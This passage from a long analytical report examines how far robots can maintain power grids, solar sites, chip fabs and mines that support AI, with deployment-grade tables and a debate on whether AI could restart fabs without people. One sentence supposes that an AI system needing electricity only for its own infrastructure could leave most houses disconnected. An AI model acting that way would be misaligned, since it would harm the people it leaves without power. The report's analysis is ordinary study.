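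The number of workers depends partly on how quickly people want their electricity back. With a tenth as many workers, the repairs might take about 100 days. A utility can't keep 28,000 workers on standby for a hurricane, so it borrows crews from regions the storm missed. Robots could also travel between regions, and a fleet might do routine maintenance between storms. People's Daily (2026) describes a similar approach within one Chinese grid company, which sends repair crews and supplies to threatened areas in advance.

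Data centers would need only a small part of this effort. Most of the work after a hurricane is on distribution lines in neighborhoods. Utilities repair transmission lines first because so many customers depend on each one. An AI system that needed electricity only for its own infrastructure could leave most houses disconnected. But a transmission tower takes longer to rebuild than a distribution pole, and today's robots can do less of the work.

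### Deployment grades

The table separates tasks that robots do from tasks in which they only assist. For example, crews routinely use a Quanta arm when rebuilding a line, but this counts as assistance because the crew does the rebuilding.

| Task | Deployment grade | Main evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring substations | Routine use without people on site | Hunan's control room watches substations remotely |
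| Inspecting lines by drone | Routine use with people on hand | Automatic routes in Hunan, but pilots still travel to many American sites |
| Holding live wires during repairs | Routine use with people on hand | Boom-mounted arms, with a crew doing the repair |
| Connecting wires on live 10-kilovolt lines | Routine use with people on hand | Robots in many Chinese regions, usually with a remote operator |
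| Replacing an insulator on a 10-kilovolt line | Pilot | The repair in Zhenjiang |
| Removing ice and making minor repairs on transmission lines | Pilot | State Grid's and Hydro-Québec's robots |
| Stripping and welding substation cables | Pilot | One renovation in Zhenjiang |
| Attaching devices from a drone that lands on the line | Demonstration | AERIAL-CORE's tests on a real line |
| Replacing and tensioning a fallen wire | No robot | Long, flexible wire and work at several poles |
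| Replacing a broken pole or tower | No robot | Machines lift and hold, but people direct and connect them |
| Replacing a large transformer | No robot | Extreme weight and custom designs |
| Overhauling a power-plant turbine | No robot | Many different parts and precise reassembly |

The grade for connecting wires is generous, since some Chinese power companies have used their robots only once or a few times. Grading the task as a pilot would be reasonable for those companies, but less so for China as a whole.

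### Building new supply

Construction is often easier to automate because the builder can choose the site and repeat one design. In Louisiana, ten machines from the American company Built Robotics are driving nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground each day at a solar site for Hyperion, Meta's largest data-center project. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* that the machines do more than half of the site's pile-driving.

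Built Robotics adds sensors, cameras, GPS and software to large construction machines. At Hyperion's solar site, these machines pick up each pile, position it and drive it into the ground. The piles can be about 14 feet long and weigh 200 pounds. Crews have sent the machines to the swampiest parts of the site, so rough terrain alone does not rule out robots. But the machines work inside marked areas where every pile is nearly the same, while a line crew may find different damage at each pole.

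People still supervise the robots and supply them with fuel and piles. The company's chief executive estimates that a conventional crew would need three to four times as many workers for the same output. He has an interest in a high estimate, but a large reduction in labor is plausible for such repetitive work. This counts as routine use with people on hand on the scale of deployment grades.

The robots add to the electricity supply but do not repair anything. They may increase the need for line work, because Meta is working with the utility Entergy to add clean energy to the grid. If the solar farm supplies Hyperion through the grid, its electricity must travel over lines and through transformers that people maintain.

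Robots and drones also help build new lines. Crews use drones to fly a light rope from tower to tower, then use it to pull heavier ropes and finally the wire. ChinaNews' *Domestically Produced Robot Achieves Unmanned High-Altitude Power Operations* (2025) describes a State Grid robot that installs spacers, which keep parallel wires apart. Maintworld's *World's first robotic installation system for overhead power line spacers* presents a similar robot from two North American companies. A robot installing spacers repeats one movement along a new, undamaged wire, so its success is weak evidence that it could rebuild a fallen line.

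### Generating electricity on site

A data center can reduce its dependence on power lines by generating its own electricity, as the AI company xAI has done with gas turbines at its Memphis site. The power then travels a short distance through cables that the operator can bury, so a storm is much less likely to interrupt it. The site still needs transformers, switchgear and turbine mechanics. It also depends on a gas pipeline, which has its own compressors, valves and repair crews.

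Solar panels and batteries remove the need for fuel deliveries, but a large data center needs a huge number of them. Consider a 100-megawatt data center in a sunny place. If the panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, 400 megawatts of panels would match its yearly consumption. To allow for winter and battery losses, suppose the operator installs 600 megawatts:

600,000,000 watts ÷ 600 watts per panel = 1,000,000 panels

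Storing enough electricity for 16 hours would take 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, or 400 container-sized units of 4 megawatt-hours each. Several cloudy days in a row could still drain them, so the operator would need more panels and batteries, a backup generator or a grid connection. Hyperion, which is expected to provide more than two gigawatts of computing capacity, would need at least 20 times as much equipment.

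If one panel in 2,000 fails each year, the smaller site would have 500 failures a year, or about ten a week. It would also need inverters to convert the panels' direct current to alternating current. If it had 2,000 inverters that each lasted 12 years, workers would replace about three a week. These rates are only illustrative. Technicians' work would shift mostly to swapping standard parts near the ground, and many repairs could wait, since losing one panel in a million barely reduces the site's output.

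Solar farm maintenance suits robots better than line repair does. Waterless robots already routinely clean panels at some desert solar farms, often at night with nobody nearby. The American power company AES has a robot called Maximo that lifts new panels into place. Replacing a failed panel in an existing row would be harder, because the robot would also have to undo clamps and electrical connectors, but the parts and their positions would be known.

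Batteries can also help without replacing the grid. State Grid reports that its power supply was 99.936 percent reliable in 2025, or about 5.6 hours of outages a year. A data center with 16 hours of storage could run through most outages of that length, giving line crews more time to arrive. But a fallen transmission tower could take far longer to replace.

Generating power on site therefore reduces urgent line work, but it increases dependence on factories. Batteries wear out after perhaps 15 to 20 years and solar panels after 25 to 30, and replacing them requires mines, materials plants and transport. Fabs, mines and other sites in the AI supply chain would also need their own power equipment, or lines that somebody could repair.

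## Keeping chip factories running

Fabs have automated far more of their daily work than power utilities have. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* describes people as "barely present at all" in the cleanrooms of the leading fabs in Arizona, Texas, Korea and Taiwan. But these fabs still have large staffs. TSMC originally expected its first three Arizona fabs to employ about 6,000 people, or 2,000 each, which is many times the staff of a typical AI data center. Much of fab employees' physical work is looking after the machines.

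### Why a fab looks automatic

A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab and goes through more than 1,000 steps. It travels in a sealed plastic carrier that holds up to 25 wafers. A vehicle on a ceiling track takes the carrier to the next production machine, called a tool, and lowers it onto a shelf at the front. The tool opens the carrier, and a small robot arm inside moves the wafers into a processing chamber.

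Software schedules all of this. It tracks which steps each wafer has completed, which tools are free and which are due for maintenance. It also sends each tool a recipe, a list of settings such as gas flows, temperatures and times. Operators respond to alarms, often from a control room outside the cleanroom.

Chipmakers had good reasons to automate this work early. People shed skin and fibers, and a single particle can ruin a chip. A full carrier weighs about 9 kilograms, and dropping it could destroy $500,000 worth of product if each finished wafer sells for $20,000.

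Small errors also add up over so many steps. If 99.9 percent of chips survive each of 1,000 steps, the share that survives all of them is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37 percent

If 99.99 percent survive each step, a process with about 1,000 steps has an overall yield of about 90 percent. Machines that work the same way every time are therefore valuable even where labor is cheap.

The industry also designed its equipment for robots. When chipmakers moved to 300-millimeter wafers, they agreed with toolmakers on standards for the wafer carrier and the shelf that receives it. Data-center operators have not yet standardized the part of a transceiver that a technician grips.

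Many older fabs lack ceiling tracks, so people still carry wafers. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, expects to put more than 100 humanoids into its older fabs over the next few years. Tom's Hardware notes that the company has shown a video of one loading a wafer carrier into a tool, a job that specialized equipment does in newer fabs. The humanoids would mainly help STMicroelectronics catch up with newer fabs without rebuilding its factories.

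### What people still do

Technicians clean tool chambers, replace worn parts, and change pump oil and filters. After opening a tool, they have to requalify it by showing with measurements that it produces acceptable wafers again. Engineers investigate when a tool fails without warning or its results slowly drift.

Software can match faults with familiar symptoms to earlier cases, but some faults are new. Suppose one chamber starts leaving particles near the edge of every tenth wafer. The particles might come from a flaking wall, a worn valve or a robot arm that scrapes the carrier. An engineer could run wafers through part of the tool at a time, compare the chamber's sensor readings with those of an identical chamber, and swap suspect parts between the two. Each test takes production time, so it helps to have a good guess about where to start.

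Even planned work is hard to do consistently. Applied Materials' *tool talk*, a maintenance guide from one of the largest toolmakers, warns that technicians often miss items that should be on a checklist.

### Cleaning an etch chamber

An etch tool removes the parts of a wafer that a mask leaves exposed. It fills a vacuum chamber with gas and uses radio-frequency power to turn the gas into plasma, a mixture of charged and reactive particles that etches the wafer. Some of the removed material sticks to the chamber walls as a polymer film, which can flake onto later wafers. The plasma also wears down the edge ring, a replaceable part that surrounds the wafer.

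The tool can remove much of the film with a cleaning plasma, but technicians eventually have to open the chamber and clean it by hand, a job called a wet clean. Applied Materials says chipmakers schedule chamber cleaning by wafers processed or hours of radio-frequency power. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning*, a guide from another toolmaker, suggests that hundreds of those hours may pass between wet cleans. A chamber that runs its plasma for half of each day would reach 360 hours in a month.

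The times in this table are illustrative, since they vary widely among tools and chipmakers.

| Stage | Hours | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down | 1–2 | Software sends wafers to other chambers. Technicians flush out hazardous gases, let the chamber cool and lock off its power and gas supplies |
| Opening | 1 | Technicians lift the lid and remove the edge ring and other worn parts |
| Cleaning | 2–4 | They wipe off the polymer, inspect the seals and fit new or refurbished parts |
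| Closing | 1–2 | They tighten the bolts evenly and reconnect the supplies |
| Testing the vacuum | 2–4 | Pumps remove the air, and technicians check for leaks |
| Conditioning and requalifying | 3–6 | The tool processes test wafers, and other machines measure them |

The whole job takes 10 to 19 hours, of which roughly half is work with the hands.

To check for leaks, technicians close the valve between the chamber and its pump and watch the pressure. If it rises from 1 to 6 millitorr in five minutes, the rate is 1 millitorr per minute (atmospheric pressure is 760,000 millitorr). A leak lets in air steadily, so the pressure keeps rising at the same rate, while water evaporating from freshly wiped walls makes it rise quickly at first and then level off. A technician who mistakes moisture for a leak might open the chamber again unnecessarily.

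Plasma-Therm recommends recording how quickly a new tool pumps down and how fast its pressure rises, so that technicians can compare later results with those from a clean machine. Applied Materials describes software routines that do part of this work by testing gas flows and leaks without anyone opening the chamber.

A clean chamber isn't ready for production, because its bare walls react with the plasma differently from walls with a thin coating. The details depend on the tool. For a deposition tool, which adds material to the wafer, *Decontamination of a plasma reactor using a plasma after a chamber clean* (Gupta, 1998), a patent assigned to Applied Materials, describes running a plasma of inert gas to remove fluorine and other contaminants. Seasoning the chamber, typically by coating its walls with a thin film, then blocks or slows the release of whatever remains.

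Finally, the tool processes test wafers. A measuring machine counts the particles on them and checks how evenly the tool etched the surface. One common measure of unevenness is

U = (fastest − slowest)/(2 × average)

If the etch rate ranges from 196 to 204 nanometers per minute and averages 200, U is 2 percent. If that and the other results are within their limits, the chamber can return to production. If the rate is wrong only near the edge, the technicians may have seated the edge ring badly, in which case they have to open the chamber again.

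### Lam's maintenance robot

Lam Research, a large American maker of etch and deposition tools, sells Dextro, a robotic arm on a cart, for some of these steps. Staff guide the cart to a tool and dock it there, and a technician or engineer then operates the arm remotely (Oitzman, 2024, *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*).

Lam Research (2024) listed three tasks at the launch and made a claim about each:

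- Dextro installs and compresses replaceable parts more than twice as accurately as a person does.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum to exact specifications, a task with an error rate of up to 5 percent by hand.
- It removes polymer from the side walls without anyone having to take apart the lower chamber. People who do this by hand need heavy breathing equipment.

These are Lam's figures, and some are hard to interpret. If technicians got 5 percent of individual bolts wrong, they would tighten a set of 20 correctly only 36 percent of the time. The 5 percent is therefore probably a worst case, or it includes very small deviations. Lam also claims "sub-micron precision", but Dextro uses a standard UR5e arm, which Universal Robots, the arm's manufacturer, rates as repeatable to within 30 microns. The docking system or the attachments might provide the extra precision. The arm can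 lift only 5 kilograms, so people or hoists have to handle heavier parts.

Lam said at the launch that several advanced fabs were already using Dextro. It quoted only one customer, Samsung, whose head of memory etch technology said that error-free maintenance helps improve yield, the share of chips that work. His endorsement appeared in Lam's own announcement, but it is stronger evidence than general praise because a chipmaker can measure its yield precisely.

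In mid-2026 Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said the number of maintenance tasks Dextro could automate had doubled since January, according to *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Statementdog's transcript of the company's earnings call. Chipmakers first used Dextro in making flash storage and are starting to use it for DRAM, the working memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Archer said adoption was rapid but the rollout was in its "very early stages". FN2, which publishes automated summaries of earnings calls, reports that Lam has scheduled the first delivery of a Dextro for a deposition tool.

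### How much time the robot saves

A Lam manager told Oitzman that one Dextro task takes up to 30 minutes, including docking, and that people typically take two to four times as long. He also said one robot could serve up to 100 chambers if each needed it once a month. At 30 minutes per visit, that is 50 hours of work a month, even less than the hypothetical line-repair robot would do. Dextro would be busier if it did several tasks per visit.

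In a hypothetical fab with 1,000 such chambers, each chamber needs a monthly wet clean that takes two technicians seven hours each. The cleaning takes 14,000 hours of labor a month, the work of nearly 90 full-time technicians. If Dextro saves 30 to 90 minutes per clean and one technician would otherwise have done that task, the fab saves 500 to 1,500 hours a month, the work of about three to nine technicians. The fab would need ten robots, and someone would still have to operate them.

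The extra production time is also small. A month has about 730 hours, so saving 30 to 90 minutes makes each chamber available for 0.07 to 0.2 percent more of the month. Avoiding mistakes could save as much time. If one clean in ten fails requalification and each failure adds 15 hours, preventing all of them would save an average of 1.5 hours per clean.

These gains can still be worth paying for. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%* reports that chipmakers are using about 100 percent of their capacity, so they can probably sell any extra output. For a fab with $10 billion in yearly sales, 0.2 percent more output is worth $20 million if etching is the bottleneck. However, Lee asked in the debate whether fabs would run dramatically faster without people. Automating this kind of maintenance doesn't seem to make them dramatically faster, although better yield could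 add more than the time savings do.

### Other robots in fabs

Samsung set up a permanent team in September 2026 to develop its own robots for chip plants, and maintenance will probably be the first job it tries to automate, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026). Contractors and on-site engineers do this work now. The team is still working out where robots should travel and how the plants should store parts for them. Parts and procedures differ from one tool to another, so Samsung has to standardize the work before it can deploy the robots.

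The four-legged robot Spot inspects equipment at GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker. Two of these robots work in Singapore in the sub-fab, the area below the cleanroom that houses pumps and other supporting equipment. According to Boston Dynamics (2026), they completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and mid-November, when the companies announced the figure. That is around 200 inspections per robot per day. The companies also claim that 99 percent of the robots' missions succeeded.

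Humanoid makers have few customers in AI infrastructure, but GlobalFoundries will start testing the Atlas humanoid in early 2027, the first customer outside the car industry to do so. The tests, which may or may not include repairs, are meant to find out which jobs might suit a humanoid and to begin training it for some of them.

### Lithography machines and their field engineers

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. A mirror collects the light, and other mirrors direct it onto the wafer. Tin gradually dirties the collecting mirror, so engineers have to replace it from time to time. They also have to replace the unit that produces the droplets.

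ASML's field engineers do much of this work at customers' fabs. They also install the machines, and ASML has said that installing its newest type takes about 250 engineers six months. The company had more than 44,000 employees in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and at least several thousand of them probably work in customer support.

Service is a large business. ASML's sales of services and upgrades rose 26 percent in 2025 to €8.2 billion, a quarter of its total sales of €32.7 billion. Upgrades make up a substantial part of the €8.2 billion, so it overstates what chipmakers pay for repairs.

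ASML's support engineers use AI to diagnose machines and plan preventive maintenance, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. No robot appears to do the physical repairs, perhaps partly because there are relatively few lithography machines. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, whereas Lam has more than 40,000 chambers in service for just one kind of etching. A maker of lithography repair robots would therefore have a much smaller market, though each customer might pay more because a stopped lithography machine can hold up a whole production line.

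Fabs also depend on a supply of repaired and new parts. ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts that its customers and factories return, and it buys from 5,100 suppliers. A robot that could swap a broken module would therefore keep a machine running only as long as someone repaired old modules or built new ones.

Engineers at a fab can get some of the expertise they need remotely. When the COVID-19 pandemic made travel difficult, ASML used augmented-reality headsets so that distant experts could guide engineers at customers' fabs. This resembles the arrangement Cotra and Lee discussed, in which people follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece, except that ASML's engineers were already skilled.

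### If every semiconductor worker vanished

To test how much of this expertise exists only in people's heads, Lee imagines that the industry's workers vanish but their machines and textbooks remain. He guesses that the survivors might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things about particular machines.

The survivors would have more than textbooks, because the tools and the fab's computers store recipes, sensor readings and maintenance records. But a recipe works only while the tool is in the condition its engineers expected. The records might show that someone lowered the gas flow by 2 percent but not why. If the disappearance included suppliers such as ASML and Lam, the survivors would also have no toolmakers to ask and nobody experienced in making the spare parts.

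In her debate with Lee, Cotra replied that AI systems would already have the knowledge because companies would have trained them on it. She expects companies to do this because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable, and to use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by receiving feedback on its attempts. She also said AI systems might become very good at figuring out new things. Faced with an unfamiliar task, they could read the textbooks, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects considerable progress on both within ten years.

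Lee agreed that people would try to automate the most valuable tasks. He also conceded that some AI system might by then have all the information the others needed, but questioned how much they would have.

Training on profitable tasks should work best for routine maintenance, which fabs repeat thousands of times and measure afterward. A software promotion on Nasscom Community, a site run by an Indian technology trade association, describes a chipmaker whose wet cleans had become unpredictable because so many workers were leaving. In-house training had not helped. New employees then followed step-by-step instructions on a screen and soon got consistent results. The promotion doesn't name the chipmaker, but it is plausible that much of what looks like tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down.

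Rare faults are harder, since one might occur only once at a given fab. Records are also scattered across companies, because chipmakers guard their recipes and each toolmaker knows its own machines best. An AI system trained at one company might learn little about problems at another. Cotra's argument from general ability therefore matters most for unfamiliar faults.

An AI system learning by trial and error would need fewer trials if it reasoned better, but wafers wouldn't move through the factory any faster. If a trial required a finished chip, it would take about three months, and ten trials in a row would take two and a half years. Engineers avoid much of this delay by testing a few steps at a time, which may take only hours or days, and by running many tests at once. An AI system could do the same. An estimate of decades therefore seems too long if the tools still work and spare parts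 are available, but plausible if the survivors also have to relearn how to make the tools.

### Evidence from new fabs abroad

Nobody has run Lee's experiment, but companies that build fabs in new countries have to move their expertise there. Intel has long used a method called "Copy Exactly!", in which a new fab reproduces an existing one down to details such as pipe dimensions. The method makes sense because engineers can't always tell in advance which details matter. That supports Lee's claim that written theory is not enough to run a fab, but the method also shows that a company can transfer a process without understanding every part of it.

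TSMC's fab in Arizona opened late and still relies on engineers from Taiwan, which suggests that the expertise was hard to find elsewhere. Yet the fab began volume production in late 2024, and the head of TSMC's American business said that year that its early yield was about 4 percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. This was the company's own figure, but it suggests that a largely new workforce can learn the work within a few years if experts are there to teach it.

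TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, also started production in late 2024, less than three years after construction began. It makes less advanced chips, and it too had experienced staff from Taiwan. Neither project shows how long it would take to learn to run a fab without teachers, as in Lee's thought experiment.

In October 2022, new American export rules led Lam and KLA, which makes inspection equipment, to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of flash storage. The company had to scale back its expansion plans, but it kept producing chips and later introduced more advanced ones. It lost only part of its expertise, because its own engineers stayed and Chinese toolmakers could supply some replacements. Still, the case suggests that a fab with experienced staff can keep running for at least several years after losing some field engineers.

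These cases all involve people learning from people, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. A stronger test of Cotra's view would be whether an AI system could guide new technicians through an unfamiliar fault in a working fab without an experienced engineer's help. Success would show that AI could replace the engineer's expertise, even if technicians still had to do the physical work.

### Deployment grades

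The grades below separate complete jobs from the parts that robots can already do. Carrying wafers gets the top grade because the vehicles can run through empty aisles for long periods, although technicians still have to free stuck vehicles.

| Task | Deployment grade | Main evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying wafers in a new fab | Routine use without people on site | Standard carriers and ceiling tracks |
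| Operating production tools | Routine use with people on hand | Software runs the recipes, and staff respond to alarms |
| Inspecting equipment in the sub-fab | Routine use with people on hand | Spot at GlobalFoundries |
| Selected steps of planned etch-tool maintenance | Routine use with people on hand | Dextro, operated by a technician |
| Loading tools in an older fab with a humanoid | Demonstration | STMicroelectronics' video |
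| A complete wet clean, from shutdown to requalification | No robot | Heavy parts, varied designs and many different steps |
| Replacing modules in a lithography machine | No robot | Few machines and very delicate parts |
| Diagnosing and repairing an unfamiliar fault | No robot | Software helps with diagnosis, but people run the tests and replace the parts |

Dextro's grade depends mostly on Lam's account of its customers. If only a few fabs use it regularly, "pilot" would be more accurate.

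## Mining and refining the raw materials

Some mines have automated transport almost as fully as new fabs have, although mine trucks carry hundreds of tons over dirt roads. Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, introduced the first commercial system for driverless haul trucks in 2008 and recently put its 1,000th such truck into service, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. Special-purpose robots are therefore already used in one of the earliest stages of the AI production stack, though people still do most of the repairs.

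### How a driverless haul truck works

A haul truck takes rock from an excavator to a crusher or waste dump and returns empty. Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that hauling suits automation because the trucks repeat their routes in a controlled environment, whereas blasting and equipment maintenance are less predictable.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence*, describe a system called YuGong that runs trucks at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in northern China. Each trip has four stages:

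1. Dispatch software assigns the truck to an excavator and plans a route on a three-dimensional map, which the system updates as digging changes the mine.
2. The truck drives there, using satellite positioning and motion sensors to track its location. Lasers, radar and cameras detect obstacles, and the truck stops if a person steps into its path.
3. A sensor on the excavator's boom reports the position of the bucket. The truck reverses to that point, and the excavator fills it.
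4. The truck drives to the dump, reverses to the edge and tips out its load. This is one of the riskiest stages, because the ground is soft and the edge moves as material piles up.

Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest mining companies, has more than 50 driverless trucks at Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore mine in Western Australia. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that every staffed vehicle entering the trucks' zone carries a precise GPS unit, and the trucks slow down or stop if they get too close to the vehicle. A screen in the vehicle shows where each truck is about to go. However, rough roads made some trucks stop unnecessarily, and trucks elsewhere have lost traction on wet roads.

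### How many there are

The research firm GlobalData was tracking 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, according to its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment to drive themselves but may still have drivers. China had 3,843, or about two-thirds, followed by Australia, Canada and Chile.

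China had 2,090 autonomous mining trucks in 2025, up from 562 in 2024, according to the trade publication Mining Technology. The worldwide total in 2025 was a little over 3,800, and China accounts for more than 90 percent of the growth since then. The three largest operators are Guanghui Energy, CHN Energy and Yankuang Energy, all Chinese companies with major coal businesses, followed by BHP and Rio Tinto. The leading makers are the Chinese firms Tonly and LGMG, ahead of Komatsu and the American company Caterpillar. Many Chinese trucks are smaller than the 300-ton models used in Australia, so China's share of the rock moved by autonomous trucks is probably below two-thirds.

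Few mining machines are driverless so far. Mining Technology cites a GlobalData estimate that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely controlled machines make up 4.2 percent of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders. But Construction Equipment Guide's *Milestone* (2022) reports that Caterpillar said in 2022 that automation was becoming viable for smaller mines, with fleets of fewer than 15 trucks, whereas the early adopters had more than 70.

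### Effects on output and staff

Chen and colleagues tested YuGong over a long period with five trucks that each carry 220 tons. The maximum number of daily trips per truck rose from 26 with human drivers to 35 with YuGong, and fuel use per ton fell by 12 percent.

Human crews lost two hours a day to shift changes, so they made 26 trips in 22 hours, or one about every 51 minutes. The driverless trucks made 35 trips in 24 hours, or one every 41 minutes. The extra two hours explain only two or three of the nine additional trips. Faster loading and unloading saved less than a minute per trip, so most of the improvement came from faster driving and less waiting.

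Some of the researchers work for Waytous, a company that sells driverless mining systems, and their figure is a maximum, not an average. Rio Tinto reports smaller gains. The head of its mines in the region estimates that automation raised productivity by about 15 percent. According to Rio Tinto, in 2017 each autonomous truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, and loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less per unit. Mines commonly service haul trucks about every 500 hours, so 700 extra hours would add at least one service per truck each year.

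Rio Tinto has about one controller for every 25 autonomous trucks, so more than 360 trucks need around 15 controllers at a time instead of 360 drivers. This 96 percent reduction is within the 95 to 99 percent range that Lee predicted.

Automation reduces a mine's total staff by a much smaller proportion. About 400 people are at Greater Nammuldi at any one time. With two 12-hour shifts, 50 conventional trucks would need about 100 drivers on site. If the 400 people include both shifts, automation has reduced the number on site by about a fifth.

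Evidence from BHP is broadly consistent with this. In August 2026 the company told staff at its Mining Area C iron ore mine that it would cut jobs as it introduced more driverless trucks. Industry sources estimated the losses at up to about 10 percent of 1,596 workers, according to Rauso's *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine*. That estimate doesn't account for workers who may move to other jobs at BHP, and covers only the last stage of the rollout. Rio Tinto says none of its workers have lost their jobs because of automation, since former drivers have become controllers or operate other machines.

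### Drills, trains and control rooms

Before a blast, a rig drills rows of holes for explosives. An automatic rig drives to each planned position, levels itself and drills to a set depth. Epiroc, a Swedish equipment maker, says more than 1,200 automated drills use its technology, although some need an operator to move them between areas. In March 2026, Epiroc (2026) announced an order worth 380 million Swedish kronor for a fleet of fully autonomous electric drills in Africa.

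Rio Tinto directs nearly 40 autonomous drills from a center in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers from Greater Nammuldi. The center also oversees 17 mines, parts of their processing plants and ports, and a mostly autonomous railway. The trains are 2.4 kilometers long and carry ore from 16 mines to the coast, according to the Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*. People still have to go to a train that breaks down. One driverless train hit the back of a stationary train while its front end was under repair, but the workers got out before the collision.

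Underground mines are harder to automate because the tunnels are narrow and satellite positioning doesn't work. One operator can supervise up to three underground loaders with a system from the Swedish company Sandvik, according to Australian Mining's *Sandvik pens AutoMine orders from world's biggest underground contractor*. That is far fewer than the 25 trucks per controller at Rio Tinto. A mining technology researcher quoted by Evans expects underground mines to remain only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future.

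### What people still do

To charge blast holes at a surface mine, workers clear debris around the holes, measure their depth and load the explosives. Dyno Nobel, an explosives company, has built a prototype that coordinates the whole process from a control center. The company will try the system at Copper One, a copper mine and refinery in Utah, and plans to finish a staged rollout by mid-2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Dyno Nobel announces autonomous blasting solution*. Jevons Robotics, an Australian company, has a machine that does only part of this work, finding the holes and lowering packaged explosives into them. The Boddington gold mine in Western Australia will be the first to use it, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Jevons unveils autonomous pre-split explosive system*.

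ABB has tested a robot that pushes a hose with a detonator to the bottom of a hole, then pumps in explosives while pulling the hose out. The tests took place a kilometer underground at the Garpenberg zinc mine in Sweden, according to ABB's *Automated robot charger pilot solution for remote blasting of rock face*. Engineer Live's *Experts partner to fire semi-automated, wireless development blast at Kittilä mine* reports that one operator at the Kittilä gold mine in Finland can charge the holes from an enclosed cabin. Because blasting crews are small, the danger of the work is a stronger reason to develop these machines than the savings on wages.

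**Changing tires.** Tire failure is one of the most common causes of unplanned downtime in mining, according to Australian Mining's *How OTR Tyres’ on-site tyre services keep Australia’s mine sites moving* (2026). Thermal cameras and software can find overheating tires, but technicians change tires with hydraulic lifts and other special tools. The largest tires are about 4 meters tall and weigh around 5 tons.

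Robots have begun to change car tires. Kundu's *This robot changes tires faster than any mechanic* reports the Boston company Automated Tire's claims that its robot needs 30 minutes per car, compared with 75 for a person, and that one technician can manage three robots. At that rate, with four tires per car, one technician could change 24 tires an hour. A mine with 50 trucks, each with six tires that last a year, would need 300 changes a year, which is less than two days' work for that technician. A tire robot for haul trucks would have to be far larger than one for cars and would have much less work at each site.

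**Securing tunnels.** After an underground blast, crews knock loose rock from the roof and walls, insert long steel bolts, hang wire mesh and often spray on concrete. Machines drill the holes and insert the bolts, usually with an operator in the cab. People still judge whether the rock is safe, load bolts and mesh, and deal with jams.

**Fixing conveyors.** A 10-kilometer conveyor might have 24,000 rollers under its loaded belt. If each lasts eight years, about eight fail every day. Robots are fairly well suited to replacing them because the rollers are nearly identical and their positions are known. Suppliers have built prototype robots to do this. A torn belt is harder to repair because workers have to cut back its layers, align the ends and bond them under heat and pressure.

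**Repairing trucks and crushers.** Mechanics replace engines, hydraulic hoses and wheel motors, and they use cranes to change the thick steel plates that wear out inside crushers. Electric trucks have no diesel engine to overhaul, and robots can help recharge them. The Australian miner Fortescue has adapted industrial robot arms to plug in charging cables that are too heavy and dangerous for a person to connect, according to UA.News' *Fortescue showcases KUKA robots for connecting 6-MW dump truck charging*. The company combined parts from several industries because it could not buy a finished product.

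### From quartz to a wafer

Chipmaking needs fairly pure quartz as a source of silicon and much purer quartz for crucibles, the bowls in which wafer makers melt silicon to grow crystals. The crucible slowly dissolves into the melt, so impurities in its quartz can end up in the wafer.

Most of the crucible-grade quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Quarry crews blast and load the rock, and a plant crushes it, separates the quartz from other minerals and washes it with strong acids. Automatic controls run much of the plant, while people test samples, unload acid and replace corroded pumps. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped production there for weeks. To restart it, people had to restore power and repair the roads and plants.

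A crucible factory melts the quartz grains in a spinning mold. Crucibles wear out after one or a few crystals, so wafer makers need a continuous supply.

The quartz for the silicon itself goes into an electric furnace with carbon:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Workers break up crusts in the furnace and open a hole to drain the liquid silicon, often with the help of machines. Another plant turns the silicon into a gas, purifies it by distillation and deposits it on hot rods. This takes days and is largely automatic. Workers then open the reactor and remove the rods, and they or a machine break them into chunks. At the wafer plant, workers load the chunks into a crucible and clean the furnace between crystals. Software controls the crystal's growth, and machines slice and polish the wafers.

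The world's data centers create almost no market for driverless trucks in quartz mining because they need so little quartz. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centers could need 75,000 tons of silicon a year by 2030. By the equation above, 60 tons of quartz yield at most 28 tons of silicon, so 75,000 tons of silicon require at least 161,000 tons of quartz. One 220-ton truck making 35 trips a day could move that much in three weeks.

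### From copper ore to wire

Overhead power lines are mostly aluminum, but transformers, generators, underground cables and data-center wiring use large amounts of copper. Data centers could need more than half a million tons of copper a year by 2030, according to Van de Graaf.

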